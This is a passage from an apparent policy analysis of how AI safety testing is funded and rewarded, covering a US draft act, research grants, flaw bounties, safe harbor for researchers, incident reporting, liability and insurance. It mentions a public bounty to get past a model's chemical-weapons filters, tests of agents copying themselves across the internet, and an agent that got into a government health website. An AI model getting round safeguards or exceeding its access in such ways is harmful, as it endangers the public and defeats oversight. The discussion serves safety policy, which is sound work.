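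The draft would let CAISI collect fees from verifiers and large developers, which could overcome developers' reluctance to pay for methods that their rivals will also use. In the earlier example, a $10 million method saves each of five developers $4 million, but no developer will buy it alone. Charging each developer $2 million would pay for the method and leave each one $2 million better off.

Another part of the draft would create testbeds, shared facilities for trying out AI systems under controlled conditions. The Department of Energy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI, would set them up with the national laboratories, universities and companies. They would develop automated tests that others can repeat, and give priority to security weaknesses. Users would normally have to reimburse the national laboratories for the resources they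 use, which could keep out the small teams that most need a shared facility.

The funding has become uncertain since June. The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills, and the House Science Committee approved the one on CAISI in late June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that this version authorizes only $20 million a year, though for six years. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money and could provide less.

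None of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In late November, House Republicans still hoped to pass AI legislation before the new Congress begins on January 3. *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, puts CAISI's share at $100 million a year, which matches the June draft but not the bill the committee approved.

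### Whether grants change what researchers do

A grant achieves little if the researcher would have done the work anyway. AISI tries to address this by requiring that the research "would not otherwise occur", but every applicant has a reason to claim this and the institute has almost no way to check.

The AI Security Institute could check afterwards whether its grants made a difference by following up the applicants it turned down. An earlier program, the Systemic Safety Grants, received more than 300 applications. Outside reviewers shortlisted 82, and 20 received money. If most of the 62 shortlisted teams that missed out completed their projects with other funding, the grants probably added little, but if most gave up, the grants mattered a great deal.

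Sabrina Howell (2017) compared small companies just above the cutoff for US Department of Energy research grants with applicants just below it. An early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later attracting venture capital. The announcements from AISI, the Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic give numbers of applications, awards or finished tests, which aren't enough to tell whether the money changed anything.

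Demand for grants is high. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) offered up to $2 million and drew more than 1,000 applications. Many applicants were presumably short of money, although applying takes little effort and some would have done the research without a grant.

### Whether developers' money shapes the questions

Under the terms ICTworks describes, Anthropic cannot veto or delay its grantees' findings, and grantees must disclose who paid them. These terms protect the findings from interference, but Anthropic still chose the topic, which is wellbeing. It is a serious subject, but paying customers also care about it, so the company has a commercial reason to study it. A researcher who wanted to test how well Anthropic supervises its own AI agents would need other funding.

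The AI Safety Fund has become less independent of its funders. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, ran it at first, and the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* stressed that Meridian did so independently. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over the fund. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent problems.

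This change does not prove that the choice of projects is biased. Several of the 2025 grants pay for tests of hacking and biological risks, where bad results could embarrass the companies that contributed. But outsiders cannot see the questions in the 90 or so rejected proposals, so they cannot tell whether the fund avoids some subjects.

A government can accept developers' money for research and choose the projects itself. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) describes an AISI program with $7.5 million from OpenAI and further support from Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. No single company controls the program's agenda, but AISI still has a reason to please its contributors, since they can decline to pay for the next round. A compulsory fee like the one in the draft act would remove that reason.

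### Paying for a flaw or for a better test

Flaw bounties pay people for showing that a system fails. In February 2025, for example, Anthropic invited the public to get past the filters that stop its model from answering questions about chemical weapons. About 340 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

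That works out to about $15 for each hour of effort, much less than a security firm would charge. The sponsor also doesn't pay for failed attempts. For ordinary software, Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) found that the bounty programs for the web browsers Chrome and Firefox compared favorably on cost with hiring full-time security researchers.

An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of safety. Suppose breaking a filter takes 200 hours, with an even chance of success, and a skilled attacker can earn $150 an hour elsewhere. The attempt costs the attacker $30,000 in lost earnings, so a reward below $60,000 isn't worth pursuing for the money. If the developer offers $20,000 and nobody claims it, the filter may be strong or the reward may be too small.

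Bounties also reveal little about how often a failure occurs. One successful attack proves that the filter can fail, but the failure rate could be one in ten attempts or one in a million. To estimate that rate, evaluators need a test with a representative set of attempts and a fixed scoring rule.

AISI tried paying for such tests in 2024. *Bounty programme for novel evaluations and agent scaffolding*, by Wang, Arbeid and colleagues, invited designs for tests of what AI agents can do on their own, such as copying themselves across the internet. AISI also offered to buy or license scaffolding, the tools and instructions that help an agent complete long tasks, because poor scaffolding can make a dangerous model look harmless. Applicants first submitted a design, and those who advanced received £2,000 for computing to build the test. They received the rest of the bounty only if the test met AISI's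 criteria.

A developer can confirm a flaw reported for a bounty by repeating the attack. Confirming that a test is good takes longer, so AISI kept discretion over the final payment for a test and said it would depend largely on development time and quality. A specialist could therefore spend months on a test without knowing how much it would earn. Grants spare the researcher this risk, but the sponsor also pays for projects that fail.

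A sponsor could hold back part of the prize until it knows how well the test predicts a model's behavior in real use. This would resemble the experiment in Gujarat, which paid pollution auditors more when their readings were accurate. It would work best for common failures, such as bad medical advice. For rare disasters, years might pass before one occurred and showed whether the test had predicted it.

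The Great American AI Act draft includes a prize for new benchmarks that measure how well AI can do people's jobs. NIST could add grants for designing and checking the benchmarks, which would reduce the risk that builders face. A similar prize could reward a more accurate test of hacking ability.

### Safe harbor for outside researchers

To measure whether a model will help a malicious user, a researcher usually has to imitate one. That often breaks the developer's terms of service, and the developer could respond by closing the researcher's account or suing. In 2024 about 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor, a promise of legal protection for people who follow set rules.

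Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarize a detailed proposal that they and 32 others published in 2025. They note that clauses against "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", if read broadly, can deter researchers from looking for flaws. Under their proposal, a developer would publish rules of engagement and promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that a researcher had broken them. The developer would thus give up claims it could otherwise bring so that outside researchers were free to test.

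A developer's promise not to sue researchers has limits. The developer writes the rules and could make them too narrow to be useful. The promise also binds only the developer, not prosecutors. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but that policy is about security flaws and may not cover a researcher who tests whether a chatbot encourages eating disorders. The developer can also still close a researcher's account, which may be enough to end a project.

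Protection also helps only if researchers have somewhere useful to send their findings. Longpre and Appel say that many companies offer only an email address. They want a standard report that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and, for flaws in the system's answers, estimates how often they appear. That estimate would make reporting a flaw more like measuring it. Because a trick that works on one model often works on others, they also propose a central body that would pass reports on to every affected company and publish them after a delay.

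The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would direct NIST to support a national database of AI flaws and develop guidance on when to make a flaw public. A flaw would not need to have caused harm or involved malice to qualify, so researchers could report problems early. But reporting would be voluntary, and the text includes no protection for people who report, so a researcher who broke a developer's terms to find a flaw would still risk a lawsuit by describing it.

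### Protection for people who report their own mistakes

A developer that finds a danger in its own model also worries that a regulator or court will use its report against it. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. In December 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, DC, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mistake on the same approach. That airline warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

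The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others had been reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, so they send their reports to NASA instead. NASA removes the names and publishes what it learns. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone unless they involve accidents or crimes.

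If the FAA learns of a violation other than through the pilot's report, it records the violation but waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported it within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not prevent anyone injured from suing.

The system has collected more than two million reports. They are useful for finding hazards but cannot show how common each one is, because reporting is voluntary. The same would be true of voluntary reports about AI.

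How much an AI developer gains from legal protection for reporting a problem depends on how likely others are to discover it. Suppose a company finds a violation that would bring a $10 million fine, and the regulator has a 30% chance of learning about it without the company's help. Staying silent costs the company $3 million on average, while reporting the violation costs $10 million. If reporting removes the fine, the company should report.

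A government can also get reports by penalizing developers that fail to file them. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* summarizes a House bill that would give designated developers seven days to report dangerous behavior and security failures. A late report could bring a penalty of up to $2 million, and each further day would count as a separate offense. If the regulator discovered the violation in the example after 100 days without a report, the company could owe $210 million instead of $10 million. Failing to report would then cost the company $63 million on average. The bill would keep reports from the public but let the government use them for enforcement.

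The bill's approach works well for getting companies to reveal what they already know, but less well for getting them to look for problems. Legal protection makes looking less risky, but the public may object if a company escapes punishment for a serious failure. A law could combine the two by requiring reports and reducing the penalty for problems that a company found through its own testing and fixed quickly.

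Australia is considering this kind of protection after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. In October 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended wider "limited use protections", which restrict how the government may use a company's voluntary disclosures in enforcement. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government did not mention these protections on November 10, when it announced plans for compulsory incident reports and independent evaluations. But that day it also accepted a separate review's recommendation to explore similar protections, so they may still appear in the law.

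Legal protection in aviation mainly covers individual pilots, who risk their own lives when they make mistakes and gain little from hiding a hazard. An AI company may profit from a model that endangers other people. Its protection should therefore have conditions at least as strict as those for pilots, and should not cover deliberate or repeated violations.

### Less liability for developers that pass an assessment

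The most valuable protection for a developer would be a defense against lawsuits from people its model has injured. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 offered this defense to developers of certified models. Injured people would lose a claim even though they had no say in the arrangement.

| Protection | Who gains | Who loses a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor for research | Outside researchers | The developer, which can no longer sue over good-faith testing |
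| Limits on the use of reports | The person or company that reports | The regulator, which loses evidence or a penalty |
| Defense for certified models | The developer | People injured by the model |
| Immunity for verifiers, as in the Great American AI Act draft | The verifier | People who suffer losses from a model it audited |

Whether the defense leads to better testing depends on which tests qualify. In the earlier example, half of all models are flawed, each flawed model causes 100 in harm to outsiders, and the cheap test misses half of the flaws. The table shows what the developer earns on average if buyers know how good each test is and the developer withholds any model that fails.

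| Rule | Cheap test | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| The developer pays for all harm | 34 | 45 |
| Passing either test removes liability | 59 | 45 |
| Only passing the perfect test removes liability | 34 | 45 |

If both tests qualify, the developer switches to the cheap one and earns 25 more than it would using that test under full liability. The victims bear that 25, because a quarter of the developer's models are flawed but pass, and each causes 100 of uncompensated harm. If only the perfect test qualifies, the defense is worth nothing, since a model that passes never causes harm. The developer therefore gains most from this protection when the approved test is bad at catching flaws.

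No test is perfect, so even a strict certifier would approve some dangerous models. The defense could still be worthwhile if it led companies to test their models when they otherwise wouldn't, either because courts could not trace harm to them or because they could not pay the damages. But those companies have the least to fear from lawsuits, so the defense gives them little reason to test. It appeals most to large, solvent developers, which already have a reason to be careful.

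A narrower rule would let a court presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. The injured person could still sue but might need the developer's internal records to win. A law that offered this presumption should also require the developer to hand over the full assessment.

### What buyers and insurers ask for

Unlike most customers, a government is also responsible for third parties a model might harm, so it has reason to pay for a safer model.

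In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain information from sellers of language models, including an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. For some purchases, agencies may ask for more, such as the results of tests for political bias. These rules stem from an order about ideological neutrality and were not mainly about catastrophic risk.

It is hard to tell whether the rules have changed any developer's tests, since the large developers published cards before the rules existed. A company asked for a card can submit the one on its website. A more demanding buyer could specify the test, the number of attempts and the computing limit. If a contract is worth $200 million and a rigorous test costs $3 million, the test pays for itself when it raises the chance of winning by more than 1.5 percentage points. If every bidder must run the test,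 its cost becomes part of the price the government pays.

Some insurers also use evaluations. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began to sell a policy, developed by the startup Armilla, that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the tool before offering cover, so customers need a tool that tests well to get the policy. But the policy covers reliability, which buyers already value. Other insurers have pulled back from covering AI. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard clauses to exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. An insurer that excludes these claims has no reason to ask how well the AI was tested.

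Insurance would encourage tests for catastrophic risks only if the policies were very large. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm, and a better test would halve that chance at a cost of $2 million a year. The test would prevent $5 million of harm a year on average, so it would be worth the cost to society. But if the policy pays at most $100 million, the test would save the insurer only $500,000 a year. The insurer won't lower the premium by more than that, so the discount would cover at most a quarter of the cost of the test.
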